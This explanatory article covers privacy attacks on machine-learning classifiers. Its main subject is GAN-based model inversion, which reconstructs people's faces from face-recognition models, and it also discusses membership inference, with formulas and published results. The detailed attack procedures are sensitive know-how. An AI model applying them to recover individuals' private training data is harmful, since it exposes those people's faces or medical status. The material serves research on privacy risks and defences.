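# Generative adversarial networks as privacy attacks on machine-learning models: model inversion, membership inference and defences

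## What can a trained model reveal, and what is a GAN?

Model inversion and membership inference are two attacks on the privacy of a machine-learning model's training data. In model inversion, an attacker with access to a trained model reconstructs what its training data look like, such as the face of a person whom a face-recognition system can identify. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, such as a patient's hospital file, and works out whether it was in the training data. Many of the strongest inversion attacks on image classifiers use a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that learn together to produce realistic synthetic images.

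The target model is the model under attack, and the private data are the records its developer trained it on. Public data are similar records that the attacker already has, usually about other people. If the target model recognises faces, the public data can be photographs of strangers from the web.

### What a classifier returns

Most of the research concerns classifiers, models that sort an input into one of a fixed set of classes. A face-recognition classifier typically has one class per person. For each class $k$ the network computes a number $f_k$, the logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits into positive scores that add up to one:

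$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

Logits of 5, 2 and 1 become scores of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The class with the highest score is the predicted label. The scores look like probabilities, and engineers often call them confidence values, but training shapes them only for inputs that resemble the training data. For other inputs, the scores still add up to 100%, and one of them can be very high.

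Training changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the scores on the training records match the correct labels. A network that can pick one person out of a thousand must therefore hold information in its weights about what sets that person's face apart. *The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2019) proved that the more a model's predictions depend on a sensitive feature, the closer an attacker can come to the true distribution of that feature within a class, provided the attacker has a good estimate of how the feature varies in general.

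Overfitting also leaks information. An overfitted model does better on its training records than on new records from the same population, so its scores on a record are some evidence of whether the record was used in training. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) points out that overfitting is a common reason for such differences, but not the only one.

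### What each attack wants

The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines model inversion as a procedure $A$ that takes the trained model $f$ and some prior knowledge $K$ and returns an approximation of the training data, $\hat{X} = A(f, K)$. Attackers on classifiers usually pick one class and look for inputs typical of it, rather than trying to reconstruct the whole dataset. Suppose a company's door-entry system has a face classifier with one class per employee. An attacker who has the classifier and knows which class belongs to a certain employee can try to reconstruct that employee's face. The result is a synthetic portrait, which may closely resemble the employee without matching any photograph in the private data.

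In membership inference, the attacker already has a complete record and queries the model with it to infer whether the record was in the training data. The result is a yes or no, often with a probability. Shokri and colleagues give the example of a model associated with a disease. Anyone who can show that a patient's clinical record was used to train it may have learned that the patient has the disease. On a set of hospital discharge records from Texas, their attack reached an accuracy above 70%.

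Shokri and colleagues also doubt that model inversion always breaches someone's privacy. A useful model generalises, so any link it reveals between, say, a visible trait and a gene holds for the whole population, including people whose data the developer never used. Changing the training data could not prevent that inference without making the model useless. This objection is strong when a class is a disease or a handwritten digit, but much weaker when a class is one person, because the typical features of the class are then that person's features.

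### What the attacker can see

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) says that a model can leak information through its structure or its observable behaviour. Which of these an attacker can exploit depends on their access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in each input number would raise or lower a given output. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives everyone this access. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the returned scores, like a customer of an online prediction service. With label-only access, each query returns only a predicted class. Zhou and colleagues count label-only access as black-box, but the difference matters a good deal in practice, because the attacker can tell from a score whether a small change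 to the input helped, whereas the label usually stays the same.

Most studies of image classifiers assume that the attacker knows what kind of data the target model handles and can collect public data of the same kind. They also assume that nobody in the public data appears in the private training data. Public photographs can therefore teach the attacker about faces in general, but anything specific to the target person has to come from the target model. Some experiments also give the attacker a blurred or partly covered photograph of the target.

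### From drug doses to faces

Model inversion began with tables of medical data. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) studied warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients and depends partly on variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. Medical researchers had already built a linear regression model that predicts the dose as a weighted sum of a patient's genes, age, height, weight and similar facts. Fredrikson and colleagues fitted such a model to 2,644 patients, set aside 853 others, and tried to use the model in reverse to infer genes from the dose.

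Their attacker can query the model and knows the patient's stable dose and some background, such as age, race, height and weight. The attacker also knows how common each attribute value is and how large the model's errors usually are. The procedure lists every possible patient who fits the known facts, runs each through the model, and gives each a weight. The score of a candidate genotype $t$ is the total weight of the possible patients who have it:

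$$\text{score}(t) = \sum_{x:\,x_t = t} \pi\big(y, f(x)\big) \prod_i p_i(x_i)$$

Here $p_i(x_i)$ is the frequency of an attribute value, and $\pi(y, f(x))$ is the probability that the true dose is $y$ when the model predicts $f(x)$. The attacker guesses the genotype with the highest score.

The attack correctly predicted a patient's VKORC1 variant up to 58% of the time, against 36% for always guessing the most common variant. This was within about five percentage points of a model trained specifically to predict the gene. For CYP2C9, neither the attack nor the specially trained model did better than the 75% that guessing gives, so the data contained little that a linear method could use. The attack was also about three points more accurate on VKORC1 for patients in the training data than for patients left out of it, a gap that persisted over 100 different splits of the data. This suggests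 that most of the gain came from how warfarin works in everybody, as Shokri and colleagues objected, and a little from the particular patients in the dataset.

In 2015 Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart turned to faces. Listing candidates is hopeless here, because even a colour image 64 pixels square consists of 12,288 numbers. According to the survey by Fang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), *Privacy Leakage on DNNs*, the 2015 attack instead applied gradient descent directly to the pixels of grayscale images. Ordinary training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights. The attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image $x$, step by step, to reduce

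$$L_{\text{id}}(x) = -\log p_y(x),$$

where $y$ is the class of the target person. This quantity, the identity loss, falls as the target model's score for that person rises. The attacker needs white-box access and a name. Against small networks the method produced faces that people could match to the right person far more often than chance, though Zhang and colleagues describe them as blurry and hardly recognisable, and the quality fell as the networks grew more complex.

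### Why a search over pixels ends in noise

Zhang and colleagues ran the pixel search against three deep face classifiers. The private data were 30,000 photographs of 1,000 people from CelebA, a large collection of celebrity faces. They judged the reconstructions with a separate classifier that correctly identified 96% of real photographs of the same people. It assigned none of the reconstructions to the right person, and the right person was among its top five predictions for at most 1% of them. The reconstructions showed no recognisable face, even though the target model assigned them to the intended person.

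The method did somewhat better on simpler data. It reached 40% on handwritten digits, where the private data had five classes, but 14% on chest X-rays, which is about chance for seven classes.

Image researchers had seen the same effect before. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started with random static, mutated the pixels and kept the changes that raised a classifier's confidence. Within 50 generations, a digit classifier was 99.99% confident in images that look nothing like digits. A larger network, which sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations its median confidence was 21.59%, and only 45 classes had an image that reached 99% or more. When the researchers instead evolved images from regular patterns such as stripes and symmetrical shapes, the median rose to 88.11%, though the images were still mostly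 unrecognisable.

This happens because a classifier needs to learn only the features that separate one class from the others, and an image can contain many of those without containing a face. Photographs make up a minute part of all possible pixel combinations, so an unguided search will almost always reach a high score somewhere outside that part. Nguyen and colleagues' patterned images also show that tidiness alone does not solve the problem. The search has to stay among images that look like real photographs of the right kind of subject, and the identity loss does not keep it there.

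### Generative adversarial networks

A GAN can supply that restriction. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed training two networks against each other. The generator $G$ takes a latent vector $z$, a list of random numbers, and turns it into a sample $G(z)$, such as an image. The discriminator $D$ takes an image $x$ and returns $D(x)$, an estimate of the probability that $x$ came from the real data. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to a gang of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The objective is

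$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The first average is over real images and is largest when the discriminator gives them values near one. The second is over generated images and is largest when the discriminator gives them values near zero. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise the sum of the two averages and the generator's weights to lower it. Mathematicians call this a minimax game because, as the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains, its solution involves an outer minimisation and an inner maximisation.

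In practice, training alternates between the two networks. It first updates the discriminator on a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones. It then updates the generator on images made from fresh latent vectors, using the gradient passed back through the discriminator. The generator receives no real images as input and learns about them only through this gradient.

For a fixed generator whose samples have distribution $p_G$, the best discriminator is $D^*(x) = p_{\text{data}}(x) / (p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_G(x))$. If both networks had unlimited capacity, the game would end with $p_G = p_{\text{data}}$ and a discriminator that returns one half everywhere. This result is not guaranteed for real networks, because the proof assumes that $p_G$ is updated directly, while training updates the generator's weights. Generators often suffer from mode collapse, mapping many latent vectors to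 the same few images. This would hurt a privacy attacker, because a generator that produces only a few faces probably cannot produce the target's.

Another trouble is that a good discriminator can stop the generator from learning. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, traced this to the way the original objective measures the gap between real and generated data, a quantity known as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Their example has the real data on one vertical line and the generated data on a parallel line at distance $\theta$. The divergence equals $\log 2$ for every $\theta$ except zero, so it gives no hint of which way to move. They replaced it with the earth-mover or Wasserstein distance, which *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) describes informally as the minimum cost of transporting mass to turn one distribution into the other, where cost is mass times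 distance. For the two lines it is simply $|\theta|$, which shrinks steadily as they approach. The new objective is

$$\min_G \max_{D} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[D(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}\big[D(G(z))\big].$$

The discriminator, which Arjovsky and colleagues call a critic, now returns an unbounded score instead of a probability. It must also satisfy a Lipschitz constraint: its scores for two images may not differ by more than the distance between the images. Without this limit, training could increase the objective indefinitely by scaling up every score. Arjovsky and colleagues enforced the constraint loosely by clipping the critic's weights to a narrow range after each update. They called this method "clearly terrible" but kept it because it was simple and worked well enough.

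### Searching through a generator

An attacker can train a GAN on public data, freeze it, and then search over its latent vectors instead of pixels. Zhang and colleagues were the first to attack deep face classifiers this way, using a Wasserstein GAN. Because the generator produces every image in the search, the results tend to look like faces.

Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, worked out why this helps, beginning with the gradients. The images that a generator can make form a thin surface, or manifold, inside the space of all pixel combinations. Write $L$ for the identity loss and $J$ for the matrix that records how each pixel changes with each entry of the latent vector. By the chain rule, the gradient for the latent vector is $J^{\top}\nabla_x L$, and a small step of size $\eta$ along it changes the image by roughly

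$$\Delta x \approx -\eta\, J J^{\top} \nabla_x L.$$

Multiplying by $JJ^{\top}$ keeps the part of the pixel gradient that runs along the surface and removes the part that points off it, though it also stretches some directions more than others, so it is not an exact projection. Nearly all of the gradient points off the surface and is removed. Peng and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the pixel gradient and the surface, which would be 1 for a gradient lying wholly along it. For a random direction, the cosine is about $\sqrt{k/d}$ for a latent vector of $k$ numbers and an image of $d$, or 0.09 with 100 latent numbers and 12,288 pixel values. For the gradients of ordinary classifiers, it was only slightly above this random level and stayed there throughout the attack, even as the target model's score for the chosen person rose.

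## How does a GAN reconstruct faces from a classifier?

Searching through a generator discards most of the classifier's gradient, but the small part that remains can still steer the search towards one person's face. Zhang and colleagues developed the basic method and presented it in 2020 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. According to *Confidently Wrong* (2026), modern attacks still follow it.

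The attacker has white-box access to the target model, knows which class belongs to the target person, and has public photographs of other people, with or without names attached. The attacker trains the GAN once for each target model, then searches the GAN's latent vectors once for each target person.

### Training the generator

The GAN is a Wasserstein GAN, in which the discriminator, or critic, returns an unbounded score. Zhang and colleagues added one term to its usual objective:

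$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[D(G(z))\big] - \lambda_d L_{\text{div}}(G)$$

$$L_{\text{div}}(G) = \mathbb{E}_{z_1, z_2}\left[\frac{\|F(G(z_1)) - F(G(z_2))\|}{\|z_1 - z_2\|}\right]$$

$F$ is the part of the target model that turns an image into a list of features, which the last layer then turns into scores. The diversity term $L_{\text{div}}$ is the distance between the features of two generated images, divided by the distance between the random latent vectors that produced them. The generator is trained to increase this ratio, with a weight $\lambda_d$ of 0.5.

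The term pushes the generator to spread its faces out in the target model's feature space. Without it, the generator could produce a thousand faces that look different to a person but have almost the same features in the model. The model's scores would then hardly vary from face to face, and the attacker could not tell which face came closest to the target.

The diversity term ties the GAN to one target model, because $F$ belongs to that model. A plain Wasserstein GAN depends only on the public photographs, so an attacker could use one GAN against any number of classifiers. When Zhang and colleagues compared many target models, they dropped the term to avoid training a new GAN for each.

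### Searching for the latent vector

Once the GAN is ready, the attacker looks for the latent vector $z$ with the lowest total loss:

$$\underbrace{-D(G(z))}_{\text{prior loss}} \;+\; 100 \times \underbrace{\big(-\log p_y(G(z))\big)}_{\text{identity loss } L_{\text{id}}}$$

The prior loss is low when the critic gives the image a high score, meaning that the image resembles a real photograph. The identity loss is the same as in the pixel search, with $y$ as the target person's class, and its weight is 100. The search still needs the critic because the generator turns some latent vectors into distorted faces.

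As an example of one update, suppose the latent vector holds 100 numbers. The attacker draws them at random from a normal distribution, and the generator turns them into a 64×64-pixel face. The target model gives this face a score of 1% for the target person, so the identity loss is $-\log 0.01 = 4.61$, or 461 after multiplying by its weight of 100. If the critic's score is 2, the prior loss is −2 and the total loss is 459.

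The attacker now computes how each latent number affects this total, working backwards from the scores. The identity loss changes by $p_k - 1$ for each unit of the target person's logit and by $p_k$ for each unit of anyone else's. At a score of 1%, raising the target's logit by a small amount lowers the identity loss by 0.99 times that amount, so the pull is nearly as strong as it can be. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in a neural network, carries this signal through the target model to the pixels. There it joins the critic's signal, and the generator's Jacobian matrix $J$ carries the sum to the latent vector:

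$$g = J^{\top}\big(100\,\nabla_x L_{\text{id}} - \nabla_x D\big)$$

The attacker then changes the latent vector by gradient descent with momentum, which keeps a running total $v$ of past gradients so that the search does not zigzag:

$$v \leftarrow 0.9\,v + g, \qquad z \leftarrow z - 0.02\,v$$

The new latent vector gives a slightly different face. If the target's score has risen to 2%, the weighted identity loss has fallen by 69, and the critic's score would have to drop by 69 to cancel the gain. The target model therefore dominates early in the search. Later, a rise from 98% to 99% lowers the weighted loss by only about 1, so the critic has much more influence.

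The attacker repeats this step 1,500 times. A search can end in a poor local minimum, a point where no small change helps, so the attacker runs it from five random starting points and keeps the result with the lowest identity loss. The attacker can do this without a photograph of the target, because the identity loss depends only on the target model's score.

### How well it worked on faces

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on the same three classifiers, trained to recognise 1,000 people, on which the pixel search had failed. The networks were, from least to most sophisticated, VGG16, ResNet-152 and face.evoLVe, which was then among the best face-recognition networks. The public data came from the other people among the 10,177 in CelebA. A reconstruction counted as successful if the evaluator, the same separate classifier as before, assigned it to the right person. *Revisiting Model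 Inversion Evaluation* (2025) disputes this standard.

The attack accuracy was 28% on VGG16, 44% on ResNet-152 and 46% on face.evoLVe. The right person was among the evaluator's top five guesses for 53%, 72% and 76% of the reconstructions, respectively. The pixel search had an attack accuracy of zero, and guessing at random among 1,000 people would succeed 0.1% of the time.

Because a realistic face might resemble someone in the private data by chance, Zhang and colleagues also generated control faces with a GAN trained only on the public data, without using the target model. The evaluator matched none of these faces to the right person, so the identifying information in the successful reconstructions must have come from the target model. In the evaluator's feature space, the reconstructions from face.evoLVe were also about 19% closer than the control faces to the nearest real photograph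 of the target person.

The evaluator used the same architecture as face.evoLVe, so it might have recognised reconstructions from that network a little more easily. The effect was probably small, because the attack did almost as well on ResNet-152.

In *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, Chen, Kahla and colleagues checked another possible explanation, that the generator had memorised a public photograph of someone who resembled the target. They compared each reconstruction with a photograph of the person in the public data who looked most like the target. The attack had made a new face instead of copying the public one.

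### Starting from a damaged photograph

Some attackers have extra information, such as a photograph that was blurred or partly covered to hide a person's identity. Zhang and colleagues gave the generator this damaged photograph as an input alongside the latent vector. For covered photographs, they also trained two critics. One scores the whole image, and the other scores a random patch on the edge of the covered area, where a bad repair would leave a visible seam.

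They tried blurred photographs and two kinds of mask. The centre mask covers the middle of the face, including the eyes and nose, but may leave the mouth visible. The T-shaped mask covers all the identifying features. The table gives the attack accuracy in each case, followed in brackets by the accuracy of the control, which repairs the photograph using public data alone.

| Target model | No photograph | Blurred | Centre mask | T-shaped mask |
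|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 28% (0%) | 43% (6%) | 78% (34%) | 58% (20%) |
| ResNet-152 | 44% (0%) | 50% (6%) | 80% (34%) | 63% (20%) |
| face.evoLVe | 46% (0%) | 51% (6%) | 82% (34%) | 64% (20%) |

The attack reached 82% with the centre mask, but the control reached 34% without the target model, so the uncovered parts of the photograph revealed a good deal. The difference between the attack and the control is a better measure of what the target model leaked, and for ResNet-152 and face.evoLVe it is between 43 and 48 points in all four columns. A damaged photograph made the final picture more accurate, but the target model contributed about as much with it as without it.

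Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the reconstructions showed the right general traits, using a classifier trained to recognise them. With no photograph to start from, the attack got the person's sex right 74% of the time, against 51% for the control, and hair colour (blond or not) right 78% of the time, against 64%. For glasses, the attack scored 90% and the control 78%, so the target model added less. An attacker who fails to recover a recognisable face may still learn some of the person's traits.

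### How much the public data matter

Zhang and colleagues tested how much public data the attack needs and how similar it must be to the private training data. They first cut the number of people in the public set from 1,000 to 250, 160 and then 100. Attack accuracy fell only from 78% to 72% on VGG16, and from 77% to 70% on face.evoLVe. They then replaced the public CelebA faces with PubFig83, a set of 13,600 photographs of 83 public figures, many of whom wear sunglasses. Accuracy dropped to between 48% and 56% on the three networks in this test. Rotating the photographs to level the eyes and cropping away the background raised it to between 66% and 70%.

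These results come from an easy setting, so they may understate how demanding the attack is. The pixel-search figures that Zhang and colleagues give for comparison match those from their centre-mask test, which indicates that the attacker was filling in a partly covered photograph. Much of the face was already visible, so the attacker needed less from the public data.

Chen and colleagues re-ran the attack without any photograph of the target and found that its results depended much more on the choice of public faces. Against a VGG16 classifier of CelebA faces, its success rate was 21% with public faces from CelebA. The rate fell to 15% with faces from FFHQ, a varied collection of 70,000 high-quality photographs, and to 3% with faces from FaceScrub, a celebrity collection that includes many badly lit or partial faces. An attacker without a photograph of the target therefore needs public photographs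 quite like the private ones.

### Digits, X-rays and the lower figures

The attack also worked on other kinds of images. For handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues used 5 to 9 as private data and 0 to 4 as public data, so the generator had to produce digits absent from its training data. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to blend digits and enlarge the public set. Attack accuracy was 80%, twice that of the pixel search. On chest X-rays, with seven disease classes as private data and other classes as public data, accuracy was 71%, against 14% for the pixel search.

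Chen and colleagues obtained much lower figures for the same attack:

| Private data | Zhang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, VGG16 | 28% | 21% |
| Faces, ResNet-152 | 44% | 32% |
| Faces, face.evoLVe | 46% | 31% |
| Digits | 80% | 8% |
| Chest X-rays | 71% | 21% |

One reason is that Zhang and colleagues kept the best of five attempts, as judged by the identity loss, while Chen and colleagues averaged over all five. This could account for the gap on faces, but it cannot account for the gap on digits. If 8% of all attempts succeed, at most 40% of targets can have even one success among five attempts. Chen and colleagues also swapped the two groups of digits, making 0 to 4 private and 5 to 9 public, and they do not mention enlarging the public set.

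In the digit experiments, when the target was a 0, the attack tended to produce a 6, the most similar shape in the public data. The target model had been trained only on the digits 0 to 4, so it had no class for 6 and gave the image a high score for 0. The evaluator, which had been trained on all ten digits, classified the image as a 6. A high score from the target model shows only that an image fits the target class better than the model's other classes. The generator has to rule out images of anything else, and it can do that only if the public data contain the features needed to form the target.

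Strangers' faces usually contain the features a GAN needs to reconstruct a target's face, since they combine eyes, noses and jaws in many ways. The original results for digits and X-rays depend more on the details of the experiment and deserve less weight.

### Why accurate models leak

In their theorem linking a model's predictive power to its vulnerability, Zhang and colleagues divide each record into a sensitive part $x_s$, such as the features that identify a face, and a non-sensitive part $x_n$, such as the background, which the attacker may already know. The attacker wants the distribution $p(x_s \mid y, x_n)$, which describes what the sensitive part looks like for class $y$. Given the target model $f$, the best available estimate comes from Bayes' rule:

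$$p_f(x_s \mid y, x_n) = \frac{p_f(y \mid x_s, x_n)\; p(x_s \mid x_n)}{p_f(y \mid x_n)}$$

The first factor in the numerator is the target model's score for class $y$. The second is the prior, which is how common each value of the sensitive part is in general, and the attacker estimates it from public data. The denominator is the model's score for class $y$ averaged over the prior, which makes the probabilities add up to one.

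Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which resembles the objective of the latent search. The identity loss corresponds to the first factor and the critic's score to the prior. The match is loose because a critic's score is not a log probability, and the objective includes a weight of 100 that does not appear in Bayes' rule.

The theorem measures the attacker's success with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This quantity is zero when the estimate equals the true distribution, and it grows as the estimate gives too little probability to values that are in fact common. With a minus sign in front, higher is better for the attacker. Averaging over the true distribution for class $y$ and substituting Bayes' rule gives

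$$
\begin{aligned}
-D_{\text{KL}} &= \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_f(x_s \mid y, x_n)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x_s \mid y, x_n)\big] \\
&= \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_f(y \mid x_s, x_n) - \log p_f(y \mid x_n)\big]}_{U_f} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x_s \mid y, x_n) - \log p(x_s \mid x_n)\big]}_{K}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first term, $U_f$, is the model's predictive power for the sensitive part, meaning how much better it predicts the class with that part than without it, on a logarithmic scale. The second term, $K$, measures how unusual the class is compared with the general population and does not depend on the model. So if one model has more predictive power than another for the same class, the attacker's best estimate from the first model must be at least as close to the truth.

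A small example shows what predictive power means in the theorem. Suppose half of all photographs show glasses, but 90% of the target person's do, and the attacker wants to estimate that 90%. One model gives the target a score of 8% when a photograph shows glasses and 2% when it does not. Bayes' rule turns these scores into an estimate that 80% of the target's photographs show glasses, with a divergence of 0.04. If a model ignores glasses, the attacker's estimate stays at 50%, with a divergence of 0.37. A third model gives scores of 9.9% and 0.1%, which lead to an estimate of 99% and a divergence of 0.14. The third model relies on glasses more than the data warrant, so it predicts less well than the first and gives the attacker a worse estimate.

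The theorem assumes that the attacker knows the prior. Public faces can approximate it reasonably well, but the FaceScrub result shows how badly an attack can do when the public data are a poor match. The theorem also describes an ideal attacker who computes the whole distribution, whereas the actual attack follows gradients to a single image and can get stuck. A model can therefore be easier or harder to attack in practice than its predictive power suggests. Peng and colleagues, for example, found that classifiers became more vulnerable when trained so that their gradients ran more closely along the surface of realistic images.

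Predictive power in the theorem depends on the logarithm of the model's scores rather than on accuracy, so two classifiers that label the same photographs correctly can differ in predictive power. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used accuracy as a stand-in. They compared a model's test accuracy on complete records with its accuracy on the non-sensitive parts alone, and varied the gap by changing the number of training images per class and adding the training techniques dropout and batch normalisation. Across several architectures, models with a larger gap were generally easier to attack. This supports the theorem's direction but does not test the exact relationship.

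Yeom and colleagues had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that overfitting increases the risk, even though an overfitted model usually predicts worse on new data. The two results concern attackers who want different information. Yeom and colleagues assume an attacker who already knows the joint distribution of features and labels, including what each class looks like, and wants a fact about a particular training record. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who wants to learn what a class looks like.

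The theorem therefore covers what a model reveals about a class, whether or not any particular photograph was in the private data. This helps explain why the attack still extracted information from digit classifiers that Zhang and colleagues had trained with differential privacy. Differential privacy hides the influence of single records, but the model can still learn the typical features of a class.

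## What made the later attacks stronger?

Zhang and colleagues' attack, which later papers call GMI (generative model inversion), has several parts that researchers can improve separately: the generator, the goal of the search, the loss that guides it, and the choice of starting points and final images. Later white-box attacks changed one or more of these.

### Generators that learn from the target model

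In GMI, the generator learns mostly from public photographs. In 2021, Chen and colleagues made fuller use of the target model in KED-MI (knowledge-enriched distributional model inversion). The attacker runs the public photographs through the target model and keeps the scores, which are called soft labels because they spread over several classes. A stranger's photograph might score 30% for one private person and 20% for another. The discriminator learns to predict these labels as well as to tell real photographs from generated ones. Through the discriminator, the generator learns the features that the target model uses to tell people apart.

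In *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues re-ran both attacks on a ResNet-152 classifier of CelebA faces. GMI reached 31% attack accuracy and KED-MI reached 81%.

Tying the GAN to one classifier means training a new GAN for every target model, and the gain can vanish when the public data differ from the private data. In *Plug & Play Attacks*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) attacked a FaceScrub classifier with GANs trained on FFHQ, whose photographs show the whole head and the background. KED-MI scored 6%, less than GMI's 13%. They suspected that a generator tied so closely to one classifier tends to produce fooling images, which get high scores from the classifier without resembling the person.

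PLG-MI (pseudo-label-guided model inversion), a 2023 attack, uses a conditional GAN, whose generator receives a class label alongside the latent vector. The public photographs have no labels for the private classes, so the attacker picks the photographs that score highest for each private person and labels them as that person. The generator learns to make a different kind of face for each label, so the search for one person begins among faces that resemble that person.

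Both methods still need public images that resemble the private ones as a whole. Jang, Lyu and Yang (2023), in *Rethinking Model Inversion Attacks With Patch-Wise Reconstruction*, relaxed this requirement with a discriminator that evaluates small overlapping patches. They assume only that the patches look alike in the two datasets. For instance, Korean and English writing use similar strokes in different arrangements, and their attack builds English letters from Korean strokes. Its attack accuracy was five points higher than that of earlier methods. The method suits handwriting better than faces, because a face also depends on the distances between its parts, which a small patch does not show.

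### Recovering a range of faces

GMI returns one portrait per search. A person's real photographs vary in expression, lighting and pose, and an impostor may need to pass a check on a whole series of images. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*, therefore tried to recover the distribution of images in the target class. Their attack looks for a distribution $q$ of latent vectors that minimises

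$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[-\log p_y(G(z))\big] + \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term is the identity loss averaged over $q$. The second is the KL divergence between $q$ and $p(z)$, the distribution of latent vectors from which the GAN learned to make faces in general. If $q$ shrinks to a single point, the second term becomes very large, so the attack has to keep some variety in its latent vectors. KED-MI also learns a mean and a spread of latent vectors for each person, but it has no such term, and Wang and colleagues showed that the best spread is then zero in theory.

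The number $\gamma$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and variety. The best $q$ is proportional to

$$p(z)\; p_y(G(z))^{1/\gamma}.$$

Suppose two faces are equally common in general, and the target model scores them 90% and 80%. With $\gamma = 1$, the first face is 1.1 times as likely as the second to appear among the results. With $\gamma = 0.1$ it is 3.2 times as likely, and with $\gamma = 0$ only the highest-scoring face appears. An attacker can raise $\gamma$ if they doubt the target model's scores, or lower it if they doubt the public data.

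Wang and colleagues combined this objective with StyleGAN, a GAN design that builds an image layer by layer. A mapping network turns the random latent vector $z$ into a second vector $w$, and each layer of a synthesis network receives a copy of $w$. The early layers mostly control the shape of the face, and the later ones the lighting. Wang and colleagues gave each layer its own distribution over $w$, so the attack could change the face without changing the lighting. The search changed the early layers' distributions most.

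On CelebA, raising $\gamma$ from 0.001 to 0.1 lowered the variational attack's accuracy from 56% to 23% and raised a combined measure of variety from 0.61 to 0.70. The paper's own version of GMI scored 7%. The objective accounted for only part of the gain over GMI, since the best variational attack reached 37% when a simpler generator replaced StyleGAN.

The attack also reached 95% on handwritten digits using handwritten letters as public data. This result is weaker than it seems because, as Jang and colleagues point out, the letters O, I, Z, A, S, t and g have nearly the same shapes as 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9.

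### A ready-made generator

The Plug-and-Play Attack (PPA) of Struppek and colleagues removes the need to train a GAN. The attacker downloads a StyleGAN2, a later version of StyleGAN, already trained on faces, and can use it against any face classifier. The search adjusts $w$ instead of $z$ because facial features are less entangled in $w$, so changing one disturbs the others less.

PPA also drops the discriminator's score from the search, because that score pulls the images towards the style of the public photographs, which may differ from the style of the private ones. When Struppek and colleagues put a discriminator loss back into PPA, attack accuracy fell from 94% to 79%.

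In 2022 Struppek and colleagues used the ready-made FFHQ generator to reach attack accuracies of 93% to 95% on three FaceScrub classifiers and 73% to 83% on three CelebA classifiers. A generator trained on MetFaces, a collection of faces from works of art, still reached 73% to 80% on FaceScrub, but only 31% to 40% on CelebA. Someone with no photographs to train on can therefore attack a face classifier, but the generator must produce a wide enough variety of faces.

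Two 2024 attacks try to get past the limits of a fixed generator. One of them, IF-GMI (intermediate features enhanced generative model inversion), also adjusts the features inside StyleGAN2, partway between $w$ and the finished image. This lets the search reach faces that no single $w$ would produce. Wang and colleagues had already found in early trials that searching at an intermediate layer worked better than searching the latent vectors or the pixels.

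PPDG (pseudo-private data guided inversion) changes the generator itself. The attacker runs an attack such as PPA, treats the reconstructions as private photographs, and trains the generator a little further on them. The generator is then more likely to produce faces like the target's, and the attacker searches again. The first reconstructions must be roughly right, or the generator will learn the wrong person's features.

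### A loss that does not fade

None of these generators fixes a weakness in the identity loss. The loss's slope with respect to the target person's logit is $p_y - 1$, which has a size of 0.99 at the 1% score in the earlier example of one update, but only 0.01 at a score of 99%. The signal from the target model therefore becomes about a hundred times weaker. At 99%, the slopes for all the other logits also add up to only 0.01, so they cannot make up for it.

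A generated face can score 99% and still be wrong. Struppek and colleagues showed three generated faces that all score close to 100% but differ strongly from one another and from the target person. With the ordinary loss, most visible changes to the face happen while the score is still low. A search that starts from a bad face can therefore reach a high score and stop changing the face while many of its original features remain.

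PPA replaces the identity loss with the Poincaré distance, a measure from hyperbolic geometry:

$$L_P = \operatorname{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\,\|u - v\|^2}{(1 - \|u\|^2)(1 - \|v\|^2)}\right)$$

Here $u$ is the list of logits divided by the sum of their absolute values, and $v$ is the ideal list, with 0.9999 for the target person and zero for everyone else. The division cancels out the logits' overall size, so the distance depends on the target's share of them. The softmax score, by contrast, rises towards 100% if all the logits grow in proportion.

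For example, the logits (5, 2, 1) and their doubles (10, 4, 2) both give $u = (0.625, 0.25, 0.125)$ and a loss of about 9.0. The table shows the slope of each loss with respect to the target's logit, the first of the three.

| Logits | Target's score | Slope of the identity loss | Slope of the Poincaré loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 1 | 93.6% | −0.064 | −0.177 |
| 10, 4, 2 | 99.7% | −0.003 | −0.088 |

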